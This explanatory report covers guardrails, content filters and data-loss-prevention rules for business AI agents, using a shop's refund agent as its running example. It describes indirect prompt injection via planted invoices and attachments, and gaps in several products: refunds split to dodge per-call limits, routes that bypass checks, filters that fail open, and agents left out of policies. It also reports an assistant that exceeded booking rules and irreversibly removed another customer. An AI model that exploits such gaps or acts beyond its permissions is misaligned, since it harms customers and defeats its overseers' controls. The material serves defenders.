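# Preventive guardrails and after-the-fact detection for business AI agents

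## What is a business agent, and where can its actions be checked?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can request actions, receive the results and request further actions until the task ends. Companies use agents to process invoices, update sales records, answer customers and pay refunds. In January 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, asked for advice on securing them. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes such a system as a generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". This software is commonly called the harness. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, explained in its reply to NIST that the harness manages prompts, formats tool calls, carries context from one step to the next and keeps the loop going. A tool is a function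 that the company makes available, such as a search of the customer database. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a tool, and it contains the function's name and input values.

A program that only writes text is not an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a program as an agent only if the model controls the workflow, which excludes simple chatbots and programs that sort messages by mood. The distinction matters because an agent can make mistakes more serious than a chatbot's bad answer, such as paying the wrong person.

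Companies limit the damage with two broad kinds of control. Guardrails are automatic checks that can block, change or hold an agent's input, output or action before it takes effect. Audit logs are records of what the agent and its users did, which people search afterwards. How much either can achieve depends a good deal on how the agent's loop works.

### One refund, step by step

For example, an online shop might use a customer-service agent to answer email and handle refunds. The agent has four tools, which look up a customer, search the shop's policies, pay a refund and send an email. The shop lets it pay refunds of up to €200 without a person's approval. A customer writes that a €60 lamp arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The steps below follow the cycle in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page for software developers, and mark the places where a check can run.

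1. The harness combines the customer's email with the shop's standing instructions and the descriptions of the four tools, and sends all of it to the model. A check on the email at this moment sits at the *user input* point.
2. The model outputs a tool call: look up the customer with this address. So far this is only structured text in the harness, and no lookup has happened. A check here sits at the *tool call* point.
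3. The harness runs the lookup, and the database returns her name, postal address, orders and the staff's notes on her account. A check on this material before it reaches the model sits at the *tool response* point.
4. The model runs again with the record in its context and requests the refund policy. The policy comes back through the same two points: damaged goods, thirty days.
5. The model outputs the call that moves money: pay €60 against this order. This is the last chance for a check before the payment.
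6. The harness passes the call to the payment system, which pays and returns a confirmation number.
7. The model outputs a fourth tool call, which sends the customer an email, and then a short text with no tool call in it. That ends the loop. The harness files the text in the support ticket, and a check on it sits at the *final output* point.

Even this routine refund takes four tool calls, so the tool call and tool response check points each occur four times, while user input and final output each occur once. Step 7 needs care because the customer doesn't see the final output, only an email sent through a tool call. A shop that checks only the final output would check the ticket note but miss the email.

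Microsoft uses the same four interception points in Foundry, its service for building agents, but offers only the first and last for a model without tools. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for agent policies, has eight points, including one just before and one just after each model run. A check just before the model runs can inspect the whole context, whereas a check at the tool response point covers only the newest piece.

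### What a check has to go on

A check at the user input point has the customer's email and perhaps her address, but no order record. Nothing yet shows whether the agent will pay, ask a question or close the ticket. The check can judge whether the text looks abusive or manipulative, but not whether €60 is the right amount.

At the tool call point, the check has the tool's name and the proposed values. These alone show little more than that €60 is under the limit. The harness determines what else the check receives. Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, can consult an outside security service before each tool call. According to Microsoft, it sends that service the recent conversation, the outputs of earlier tools, the identities of the agent and user, and the model's stated reason for choosing the tool. A check could use this material to compare the €60 with the price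 in the order record. Earlier steps can also change how risky a call is. Microsoft's example is access to a chat service, which is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

Retrieved data can first be inspected at the tool response point. A check there can catch a card number in a staff note, or text that someone planted in a document, before the model receives it. A check at the final output point can have the record of the whole run, but by then every tool call has already executed.

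So checks later in the loop have more information but less chance to prevent anything. For a refund, the tool call looks like the best place to check, since the action is specific by then and the money has not moved. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Checking there also helps because in OpenAI's toolkit, where several agents can pass a task along a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer.

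### Before or after the effect

A control prevents a harm if it reaches a verdict, and the harness acts on that verdict, before the effect happens. If it reaches the verdict from records after the effect has happened, it is after-the-fact detection. This test applies to each effect separately, so the same check can prevent one effect and only detect another. For example, screening the payment system's confirmation happens too late to stop the €60 payment, but early enough to keep any personal data in the confirmation out of the email in step 7.

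An input check can also finish too late to prevent an action. By default, an input guardrail in OpenAI's toolkit runs alongside the agent to save time. *Guardrails*, OpenAI's manual page for this feature, warns that tools may already have run when the guardrail triggers. A check could therefore flag the lamp email as fraudulent a second after the refund went out. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the result, so that the same check, with the same accuracy, can stop the refund before it is sent.

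The harm from detecting a mistake late depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The shop may be able to reclaim a mistaken refund, but it can't unsend an email containing another customer's address. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A business can then use the ratings to decide which tool calls wait for a further check.

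Besides simply letting something through, a check has four responses available.

Products differ in what happens after a tool call is blocked. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In Copilot Studio, the agent stops and the user gets a notice. The first design lets the conversation continue, but the model can still pursue the same goal through other calls. If the harness rejects a €250 refund, a per-call limit does not stop the model from requesting two refunds of €125.

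Holding an action for approval pauses the run. In OpenAI's description, the harness records an interruption instead of running the tool, a person or a policy approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes from its saved state, even if that is much later. OpenAI's examples of actions to hold include large refunds. Holding works only as long as the reviewer reads the requests. Anthropic warns of "consent fatigue" in sessions with hundreds of actions, where people get used to approving requests without reading them.

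Rewriting means changing the content before passing it on. A guardrail might mask the card number in the staff note before the model receives the record, or replace the whole tool response with a notice.

Annotating attaches a warning to content and lets it pass unchanged. This prevents nothing unless a person or other software acts on the warning in time. Microsoft Foundry offers annotation alone for models, but for agents, whose guardrails are still in preview, the only option is to annotate and block.

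A control that blocks an agent's actions often produces audit records too. Copilot Studio, for example, logs every exchange with the outside security service, and Microsoft recommends using those logs to find vulnerable agents and judge how well the service performs.

### Where the harm comes from

The obvious source is an attacker, who may be the customer herself, lying about the lamp. A danger more specific to agents is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives the shop's rules, the customer's email and an attached document as text in one context. Anthropic concedes that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it. The user usually doesn't see the planted text. NIST treats "agent hijacking"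 as a form of this attack.

Microsoft gives the example of a finance agent that automatically processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An outsider sends a message that looks like an invoice but contains a hidden request for unrelated internal information. An instruction telling the agent to handle only invoices can fail because it is just more text in the agent's context. In Microsoft's example, a separate check runs before the agent searches company documents and blocks the search.

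Security engineers have long called this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning a program with wide permissions that acts on behalf of someone with fewer. Classic cases have fixes, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards language models as "inherently confusable" and advises companies to reduce the risk and the impact instead of waiting for a fix.

A user can cause harm through carelessness alone. Suppose a manager at the shop types "refund everyone who complained about the lamps", meaning the cracked ones, and the agent also pays the people who disliked the colour. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom identify ambiguous tasks as a common risk. People can also be careless when they set up the agent. In one scenario from the guidance, nobody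 rechecks a support agent's access after start-up, so an attacker who compromises one added component eventually reaches billing and refunds.

The third source is the agent's own mistake when the request is clear and no attacker is involved. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

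The last two can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from one particular sender. The user wants to delete only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes everything that meets either. Anthropic counts this as the agent's failure, though a stricter reader might blame the user's wording. For guardrail design, the evidence a harm leaves matters more than who is at fault. An injection leaves suspicious text in the context that a filter can look for. When an agent simply errs, all the text it read may be harmless, and only the tool call is wrong. A rule on refund amounts applies in both cases because it checks the tool call.

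### Wrong verdicts and missing ones

A check can make two kinds of error. A false block stops something legitimate, as when the shop's guardrail rejects the lamp refund because the customer's furious email looked like abuse. A miss lets something harmful through, such as a refund for a lamp that nobody bought.

Sometimes the check gives no verdict because it is slow or out of service. A control that fails open then lets the action proceed, and one that fails closed stops it. In Copilot Studio, if the outside service does not respond within one second, the tool call goes ahead by default, although Microsoft provides a setting that blocks it. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out. During an outage, a shop that fails open pays refunds unchecked, while one that fails closed withholds even the refunds it owes. Strictly speaking, a bad refund paid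 during the outage is not a miss, because the check never evaluated it.

An action that takes a route with no check on it is not a miss either. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. Placement coverage is the share of an agent's routes to action that pass through a control, whatever the control then decides. Accuracy concerns only the control's verdicts on the actions that reach it.

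The two need to be measured separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose the shop's agent can also run small programs that contact the payment system directly, bypassing the check on the refund tool. Out of 100 harmful refunds, 60 go through the tool and 40 through such programs. The check blocks 54 of the 60, or 90 per cent, but 46 harmful refunds still go out. A better classifier could stop at most six of those, and stopping the other 40 would require a check somewhere else.

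## How do content filters decide what to block?

A content filter is a guardrail that scores text with a classifier and acts when the score passes a threshold. The classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the one running the agent, trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. For each piece of text, it outputs a category and a score. A separate, simple rule then compares the score with the threshold and lets the text through, annotates it or blocks it.

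Microsoft Foundry's guardrails use a set of classifiers called Azure AI Content Safety. Four of them cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. According to WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, a manual for third-party software that calls the service, these labels correspond to scores from 0 to 7: 0 and 1 are safe, 2 and 3 low, 4 and 5 medium, and 6 and 7 high. Other classifiers in the set only give a yes or no, for instance on whether a message tries to override the model's instructions.

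### One angry email, two thresholds

Suppose the customer with the cracked lamp opens her email with "I hate you! You are so stupid." Microsoft uses these words as its example of low-severity hate. Assume the classifier also rates her whole email low severity.

In Microsoft's Foundry, the default threshold is medium, which blocks content graded medium or high severity and allows the rest. The email is graded low, so it reaches the model and the refund goes ahead. If the shop lowers the threshold to low, the classifier returns the same grade, but the service now returns an error and the agent never starts, which is a false block.

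The lower threshold also stops some abusive text that the default lets through. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* explains that a filter that requires a higher score may miss more harmful text, but the text it flags is more likely to be harmful. Moving the threshold therefore reduces either missed harmful text or wrongly blocked harmless text while increasing the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

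Refusals can also come from the model itself. In April 2026, a customer complained on Microsoft's support forum that ordinary requests to book medical appointments still failed with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest settings (Mujtaba, 2026, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*). The requests returned a polite one-sentence apology. When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the software normally receives an error code, so the apology may well have been the model's own refusal, which changing the filter settings would not prevent.

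### Which way the thresholds run

Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on which filter setting is strictest. In its overview of guardrails, Microsoft says the Low setting flags content "at low severity and above" but calls it the least restrictive. It says High flags only the most severe content but calls it the most restrictive. The descriptions and labels can't both be right, because a filter that stops only the most severe content stops the least. Microsoft uses the same labels on its page of severity definitions, and its setup guide tells companies to start restrictive with "higher severity thresholds".

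The descriptions of behaviour are correct, and the labels are backwards. On an older reference page, Microsoft describes filtering at low, medium and high severity together as the strictest configuration. In his post, Mujtaba likewise explains that his "Lowest blocking" setting filters high severity only. An administrator who trusted the labels would choose High for a public-facing agent and get the weakest filter that Microsoft offers without special approval.

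Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to language models, uses the same three words in the opposite order of strictness. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines High as the strictest strength.

| Setting | What Foundry blocks | What Bedrock blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | High confidence only |
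| Medium | Medium and high severity | Medium and high confidence |
| High | High severity only | Low, medium and high confidence |

Another difference is that Foundry grades text by severity, meaning how bad it is, while Bedrock grades it by confidence, meaning how likely it is to belong to the category. "You are so stupid" is mild but plainly an insult, which is one of Bedrock's categories. Bedrock's filter might therefore block the lamp email even at Low strength, where only high-confidence matches count, while Foundry's default lets it pass. A veiled threat could get the opposite grades, with high severity if it is meant seriously but low confidence that it is. A company that moves an agent from one cloud to the other therefore can't simply copy the settings across.

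AWS has since introduced an interface that returns numeric severity and confidence scores at any step of an agent's loop (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). The developer sets the thresholds and decides whether to block, pass, retry or log.

### Where guard models came from

The harm categories come from content moderation, the screening of what people post online. Two releases in 2023 adapted content moderation to language models. In April, NVIDIA published NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for placing checks, called rails, around a model. In December, Meta published Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe and to name the harm category. The list of categories is part of Llama Guard's prompt, so a developer can change the list without training a new classifier.

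Later products combined the two. In NVIDIA's example configuration, NeMo Guardrails calls two guard models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, one for harmful content and one for staying on permitted topics. IBM's filter uses the guard model Granite Guardian. Microsoft called its product "content filters" until late 2025, when it renamed them guardrails and extended them to agents (Microsoft, 2025).

### What Foundry's guardrails check

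A guardrail in Foundry is a named set of controls. Each control specifies one risk, the interception points where Foundry should scan for it, and the action to take. A company can add controls for several other risks besides the four harm categories.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields are two classifiers that check for manipulation. One scans only user input for attacks by the user. The other scans both user input and tool responses for indirect prompt injection. When a developer calls a model directly, this second check works only if the developer marks which part of the prompt is a document. If the shop's software pastes an attached letter into the prompt without the markers, the check doesn't examine the letter for hidden instructions. Microsoft applies the harm classifiers to the latest user message and doesn't rescan the conversation before it.

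Spotlighting, an optional feature, re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than its instructions. This makes the documents longer, which raises the cost and can push a large file over the model's input limit.

Personal-data detection scans the model's output and can filter out details such as names and addresses, using methods similar to those of data-loss prevention. Groundedness detection checks whether the source material supports an answer. Two other classifiers look for copyrighted text and for code copied from public repositories. Task adherence, the only one of these controls designed specifically for agents' actions, compares a planned tool call with what the user asked for.

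A block has different consequences at each point, as Microsoft describes them:

| Interception point | What Foundry scans | What follows a block |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's message | The model never receives the message |
| Tool call (preview) | The content the agent is about to send to the tool | The call does not run, and the agent stops until the user writes again |
| Tool response (preview) | Everything the tool returns | The agent stops at once and does not save the content |
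| Final output | The answer meant for the user | The service withholds the answer |

Much of this is still in preview, Microsoft's term for features it has released for testing. The preview features include agent guardrails as a whole, the two tool points, personal-data detection, task adherence, groundedness and spotlighting. According to Microsoft's overview, groundedness and spotlighting have no effect on agents, even though a company can add them to an agent's guardrail. However, Microsoft's guided setup for agents is supposed to turn on spotlighting whenever an agent calls external tools, so a company that wants it for an agent would need to test whether it is active.

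In the guided setup, a business specifies who will use the agent, where its inputs come from, whether it handles sensitive data and what it can do. The lamp shop would answer that the public uses its agent, and that the agent reads customers' personal data and calls tools with real consequences. Foundry would then propose stricter content filtering, personal-data detection, checks on tool responses and task adherence. It proposes lighter controls for an agent that only staff use. That makes sense against attackers, but it doesn't guard against a manager who types a careless refund instruction.

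For scanning to work at the tool points, the tool must also support it. Microsoft lists eight kinds of tool that do, including Azure Functions, SharePoint search and browser automation. Controls on any other tool have no effect. For example, the shop's refund tool would qualify if the shop had built it as an Azure Function.

Microsoft says each interception point adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the length of the text and the number of active controls. The lamp refund involves one user input, four tool calls, four tool responses and one final output. Scanning all ten would add between half a second and a second, which hardly matters for an email reply. An agent that makes hundreds of calls would be delayed much longer.

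According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request "still completes without content filtering" if the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time. The filter on Microsoft's models therefore fails open. The response includes an error message showing that no filtering took place, but only software that checks for the message will react to it.

### When an agent's guardrail replaces its model's

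A company can assign one guardrail to a model and another to an agent built on that model. The agent's guardrail fully replaces the model's. An agent uses its model's guardrail only if it has none of its own.

Microsoft illustrates the rule with violence detection. The model's guardrail sets it to High for user input and output. The agent's guardrail sets it to Low for both and has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses. Foundry then scans the user's messages and the final answer at Low, and does not scan the content sent to tools or the data they return for violence.

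The agent's Low setting is stricter on messages and answers than the High setting it replaced, because High blocks only the most violent text. The labels on Microsoft's page imply the opposite. Either way, the gap at the tools remains, and restoring the model's guardrail as it stands would not close it, because that guardrail detects violence only in input and output.

The replacement matters more for optional controls. If the shop put personal-data detection in the model's guardrail and then gave the refund agent a guardrail without it, the agent would run without that detection. Someone auditing only the model would still see it listed in the settings and find nothing wrong. A developer can also lose a setting by naming a different guardrail in a single request to a model, because that guardrail overrides the model's assigned one for that request.

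Foundry's guardrails also apply only to agents that a company develops in Foundry's agent service. For agents built elsewhere, Microsoft now offers separate "agent controls" under the name Foundry Safety, which check inputs, outputs and tool calls against a company's policies.

### Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor

Amazon's product serves a similar purpose with a different set of checks. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists content filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. A company can also describe topics to refuse, such as investment advice at a bank, and list exact words to block. Other safeguards handle sensitive information and check answers against source documents and logical rules. The filters can replace blocked text with a fixed message or only report what they find. They can also mask sensitive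 information and let the rest of the text through.

These checks apply to the user's input and the model's response, but not to the model's reasoning text. For a while, developers who wanted to scan tool traffic had to call the guardrail from their own code. AWS published a design for this with three checkpoints: a full guardrail, then a lighter check suited to the tool, and finally a scan for unwanted content in outside data that the tool returns. AWS recommends including fast fixed checks, such as lists of allowed values, to limit the delay.

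AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes how scanning can now happen outside the agent's code. The guardrail can run at a gateway, a server that routes the agent's tool traffic, and check each tool's inputs and outputs. Calls that go through the gateway are then checked even if the agent's code has an error.

Google Cloud's counterpart, Model Armor, screens prompts and responses for harmful content, prompt injection, sensitive data and malicious links, and can report a match or block it. Like Bedrock, it lets companies set confidence thresholds. Google names each setting after the lowest confidence that triggers it, which avoids the confusion over Bedrock's High and Low settings.

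Language coverage differs a good deal between the products. Microsoft trained and tested its harm classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The classifiers accept other languages, but Microsoft warns that quality may vary. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) compares Bedrock's two tiers. The default Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier supports more than 60 languages and handles typing errors better, but adds a modest delay. For a shop with Polish customers, neither Microsoft's tested list nor Bedrock's default tier covers the language. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* notes that the Standard tier may also process text in another of Amazon's regions, which could matter to a company that has promised to keep customer data in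 one place.

Many products stream answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it, so part of an answer can reach the reader before a classifier has scored it. Products usually solve this by holding back each chunk of text until it has been scanned. NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Guardrails shows chunks of 200 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The classifier receives each new chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one, so that it can catch a harmful sentence split between the two.

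Both clouds buffer text like this by default and offer a faster mode that doesn't wait. In the fast mode, Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and recommends that the application then remove what it has already shown. Bedrock's fast mode can't mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. For text already on the screen, the filter is therefore after-the-fact detection, and 1,000 characters is enough to include a customer's full name, address and card number.

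### Why a polite refund request passes

Suppose a customer writes a polite email asking for his €60 back because a lamp that arrived four months ago has stopped working. The shop's policy allows refunds within thirty days, but the agent overlooks the date and requests the refund.

The harm classifiers should correctly grade his email as safe on every category, and the tool call, which contains an order number and an amount, is safe too. Prompt Shields has nothing to detect, because he isn't trying to manipulate the agent. Whether the shop owes him money depends on the delivery date in the order record and the thirty days in the policy, and none of these classifiers compares the two. The woman with the cracked lamp, who really is owed a refund, gets a worse grade for losing her temper. A more accurate hate classifier wouldn't help, because the grades measure how a text reads, and there is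 little reason to expect that to correlate with who is entitled to money.

Microsoft's task adherence classifier examines the action an agent plans to take. The harness sends it the available tools with their descriptions and the conversation so far, including the planned tool call. The classifier returns true if it detects a risk, with a written reason, and false otherwise. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks how much mobile data she has used this month, and the agent's planned tool call would change her data plan. A content filter would allow this because the text is harmless, but task adherence flags the mismatch before the change happens. It would also flag a refund for a customer who had only asked when her lamp would arrive.

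This also offers some protection against indirect prompt injection. If hidden text in an attachment leads the agent to email customer records to an outsider, the email doesn't match anything the user requested, so the check can flag it without recognising the hidden text as an attack. katelynrothney (2025) lists this defence among the feature's purposes in *Keeping Agents on Track*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog. Developers who call the service directly can log the result, block the tool call or send it to a person.

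The refund for the four-month-old lamp would probably still get through, because the customer asked for a refund and the agent planned one. A fraudulent request would fit the agent's action just as well, and so would the manager's "refund everyone who complained about the lamps", which the agent carries out exactly. According to the blog post, task adherence also covers the developer's instructions, so the classifier might take the thirty-day limit into account. But the interface Microsoft documents has roles only for the user, the assistant and tools, with no separate place for the shop's standing instructions. In the lamp run the policy comes back as a tool response, so the classifier would at least receive it, but Microsoft doesn't say that it would check the purchase date against the limit.

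The task adherence check can also be too strict. In another of Microsoft's examples, a user asks an assistant to write an email to a client, and the check flags the assistant's plan to send it because the user didn't ask for that. This is sensible for an office assistant, but the lamp shop's agent routinely answers customers by email, and few customers explicitly ask for an email reply. The shop would have to measure on its own traffic how often the check would flag such replies.

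Microsoft has tested task adherence only in English, and the service returns an error for input longer than 100,000 characters. Long agent runs, which have the most material to check, can exceed that limit after tools return several documents. The harness must then either let the run continue unchecked or block it. Even on a short run, the classifier judges intent, so to enforce a thirty-day limit reliably, the shop needs an explicit rule on the refund tool that checks the delivery date.

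## How do data-loss-prevention rules recognise sensitive data?

Data-loss prevention (DLP) looks for particular kinds of data, such as card numbers or patient records, and restricts where they may go or who may process them. A DLP rule can stop an email that contains a customer's card number, which a content filter would pass because nothing in the wording is harmful. Companies used DLP long before they had agents, mainly to keep employees from emailing customer lists to outsiders or copying them to USB sticks.

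A DLP rule has a condition, which recognises the data, and an action. In Purview, Microsoft's suite of data-protection tools, the condition often refers to a "sensitive information type", a stored description of one kind of data. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* divides the pattern in each description into four parts: a primary element to search for, supporting elements, the permitted distance between them, and a confidence level.

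### Sixteen digits in an email

A 16-digit number in a customer's email to the lamp shop might be her card number or the courier's parcel number. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, Purview looks for 14 to 19 digits that fit the pattern of a card brand and pass the Luhn test.

The Luhn test is designed to catch typing errors in numbers. It doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of ten.

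The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 is well known for testing payment software. Doubling turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which add up to 22. The eight undoubled 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of ten, so one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes. If the courier's parcel numbers start with a 4, as Visa card numbers do, and are otherwise random, 1,000 emails with one parcel number each would contain about 100 apparent card numbers.

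Purview therefore also checks the surrounding text. Supporting evidence within 300 characters of the match, such as a card brand's name or an expiry date, raises it to high confidence. Microsoft's *Customize a built-in sensitive information type* includes a version of the card rule that needs no keywords but has a lower confidence level. Microsoft's documentation for an older product, SharePoint Server 2016, gives the two levels as 85 and 65 per cent.

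A company cannot work out from those percentages how many of its own matches are real, because that depends on what its mail contains. Suppose ten other customers had typed genuine card numbers. A rule that checked only the digits would flag about 110 emails, of which only 10, or 9 per cent, would contain a real card number.

Requiring high confidence would remove many of the false matches, though perhaps fewer at a shop than elsewhere, because a customer might write "I paid by Visa" next to her parcel number and accidentally supply the supporting word. Another customer might send his real card number with no words around it, and a rule set to high confidence would miss it. As with a content filter's threshold, the administrator has to choose whether to accept more false matches or more missed card numbers.

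Administrators can also add evidence that counts against a match. In an example from Microsoft, an Australian company's rule for company numbers kept matching phone numbers in email signatures. Microsoft suggests rejecting a match if words such as "Phone" or "Mobile" appear nearby, for instance within 50 characters. The built-in card type also skips the reserved numbers that banks use for testing. An administrator who tests a new rule with one of these numbers may therefore see no match and wrongly conclude that the rule is broken.

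### Exact matching, fingerprints, classifiers and labels

In exact matching, a company uploads a table of the values it wants to protect, usually as hashes, which are codes computed from the values and hard to reverse. The DLP software hashes a number in an email the same way and looks up the result in the table. The shop could use this to recognise its customers' account numbers and ignore other numbers of the same length. But the table needs regular updates and covers only data that the company holds. If the shop leaves card storage to its payment provider, for example, it has no card numbers to upload.

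Document fingerprinting suits standard forms. The software creates a compact representation of the wording in a template, such as a blank employment contract, and measures how closely other documents resemble it. It can then find a completed contract even if no line in it looks sensitive.

Companies can use trained classifiers to identify documents without a standard form, such as CVs or legal agreements. Like the classifiers in content filters, these can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance, but they also make mistakes.

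Some rules act on a file's sensitivity label instead of reading its text. A person or an automatic process tags the file "Confidential", and the rule checks for that tag. This makes the check fast and predictable, but an unlabelled payroll file gets through. Labelling old files also takes time. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a post on Albert Hoitingh's blog Information security and compliance, gives the new limit for automatic labelling in Microsoft's cloud storage as 500,000 files a day. At that rate, a company with 20 million unlabelled files would need 40 days.

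### The rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their work files, their email and the web. It runs each request with the employee's permissions, so it can't show them a file they couldn't open themselves. DLP rules can restrict Copilot further, for example by stopping it from summarising a redundancy plan for a manager who is allowed to read it. The reason given in Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* is that people can copy and share Copilot's answers, which bypasses the access controls on the original document.

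Microsoft documents three combinations of condition and action, and has since added a fourth in preview:

| What the rule detects | What Copilot does |
|---|---|
| Chosen data types in the typed prompt, with the action "processing prompts" | Gives no answer and searches neither company data nor the web |
| Chosen data types in the typed prompt, with the action "performing web searches" | Answers from company data without searching the web |
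| A chosen sensitivity label on a file or email | Leaves the content out of the answer, but may still list the item as a source |
| An email from outside the company (preview) | Leaves the email out |

The prompt rules check the user's input before Copilot retrieves anything. In an example from Microsoft, a company in a secret merger adds the project's code name as a custom data type, and Copilot then refuses any question that contains the name. A question that describes the merger without using the code name would not match that rule.

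Blocking only the web search is milder than a full block, since the employee still gets an answer and the sensitive text stays out of the search engine. Administrators can choose either action in a policy, according to Information security and compliance. One policy can contain both rules based on labels and rules based on data types, but a single rule cannot combine the two.

The preview rule for outside email is partly a defence against indirect prompt injection. It compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains and, according to Microsoft, does not inspect the body. It can't distinguish genuine customers from attackers, so at a business like the lamp shop it would exclude most of the mail that staff want summarised. Microsoft has delayed general availability from July 2026 to early 2027, according to its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot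 Chat*.

When a rule withholds a document, Copilot shows the employee a message that it left out some relevant content because of company policy. Without this message, the employee could easily mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Since autumn 2026, companies can link the message to their own help page (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*).

A policy can match sensitive data without blocking it. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode and only logs matches until an administrator switches on enforcement.

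### What the Copilot rules leave out

The largest documented gap is uploaded files. As of the start of December 2026, the prompt rules checked only the text that an employee types, so they would stop a typed card number but not a spreadsheet full of card numbers. According to Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), files that employees upload or link to in a prompt remain unscanned until a new preview arrives. Microsoft announced attachment scanning at Ignite, its November conference, and planned to release most of the features it presented there in public preview in January 2027.

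The label rule doesn't support calendar invites, and it doesn't cover emails sent before 1 January 2025, even if those emails carry the company's strictest label. Software faults can also defeat a correctly configured rule, as happened with some confidential emails in early 2026.

Until recently, the label rule was also limited to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's two cloud storage services, and Microsoft's page on the Copilot rules still lists that limit. The software found a file's label by looking up the file's cloud address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes a change in which Word, Excel and PowerPoint pass the label along themselves, so the rule works in those programs wherever the file is stored. Microsoft (2026) marked the change as launched in July.

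A new or changed policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Microsoft checks the label rule when the file opens, so if an employee labels a document "Highly Confidential" while it is open, the rule takes effect only the next time someone opens it.

Microsoft also plans to rely less on labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports a control for Cowork, Microsoft's agent for long tasks across several office programs. It would exclude files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive, even if they have no label. Microsoft expects both the preview and general availability in January 2027.

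### Which agents the rules cover

The Copilot rules also cover Copilot's ready-made agents. The two prompt rules cover agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Copilot as well, according to Microsoft (2026). The rules began to cover Cowork in autumn 2026, and by November all three established rules applied to it.

For other agents, coverage depends on the product:

| Agent | What Purview offers, according to Microsoft |
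|---|---|
| Copilot Studio and Foundry agents | Data classification, labels, DLP and insider-risk monitoring |
| Channel Agent in Teams | Data classification, labels and DLP |
| Security Copilot, Fabric and Facilitator agents | Data classification only |

Classification alone can show a company that an agent handled card numbers, but it doesn't stop the agent. Even where the table lists DLP, the rules may cover only part of the agent's loop. For Foundry agents, Microsoft (2026) announced checks on prompts, with usage-based charges and general availability planned for June 2026. The announcement does not mention tool responses. If the lamp shop's agent ran in Foundry, the announced checks would cover a card number that a customer typed in a message, but a card number in a staff note that the agent looked up would need a separate check.

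Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for registering and managing agents, including those from other vendors. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies had registered more than 50 million agents there by November 2026, six months after its launch. A registered agent can have its own identity, much like an employee, and administrators can name that identity in a DLP policy.

Data-loss-prevention (DLP) policies must include agents explicitly. A policy that covers only users and groups of users will "silently exclude" agents, according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls*. An agent outside every policy doesn't appear in the DLP activity reports either, so an administrator could mistake the lack of incidents for good behaviour. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* points out that a new employee usually comes under existing policies through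 group membership, but a new agent does not. Microsoft recommends putting agents into a security group that the policies already include, though someone still has to add each new agent to the group.

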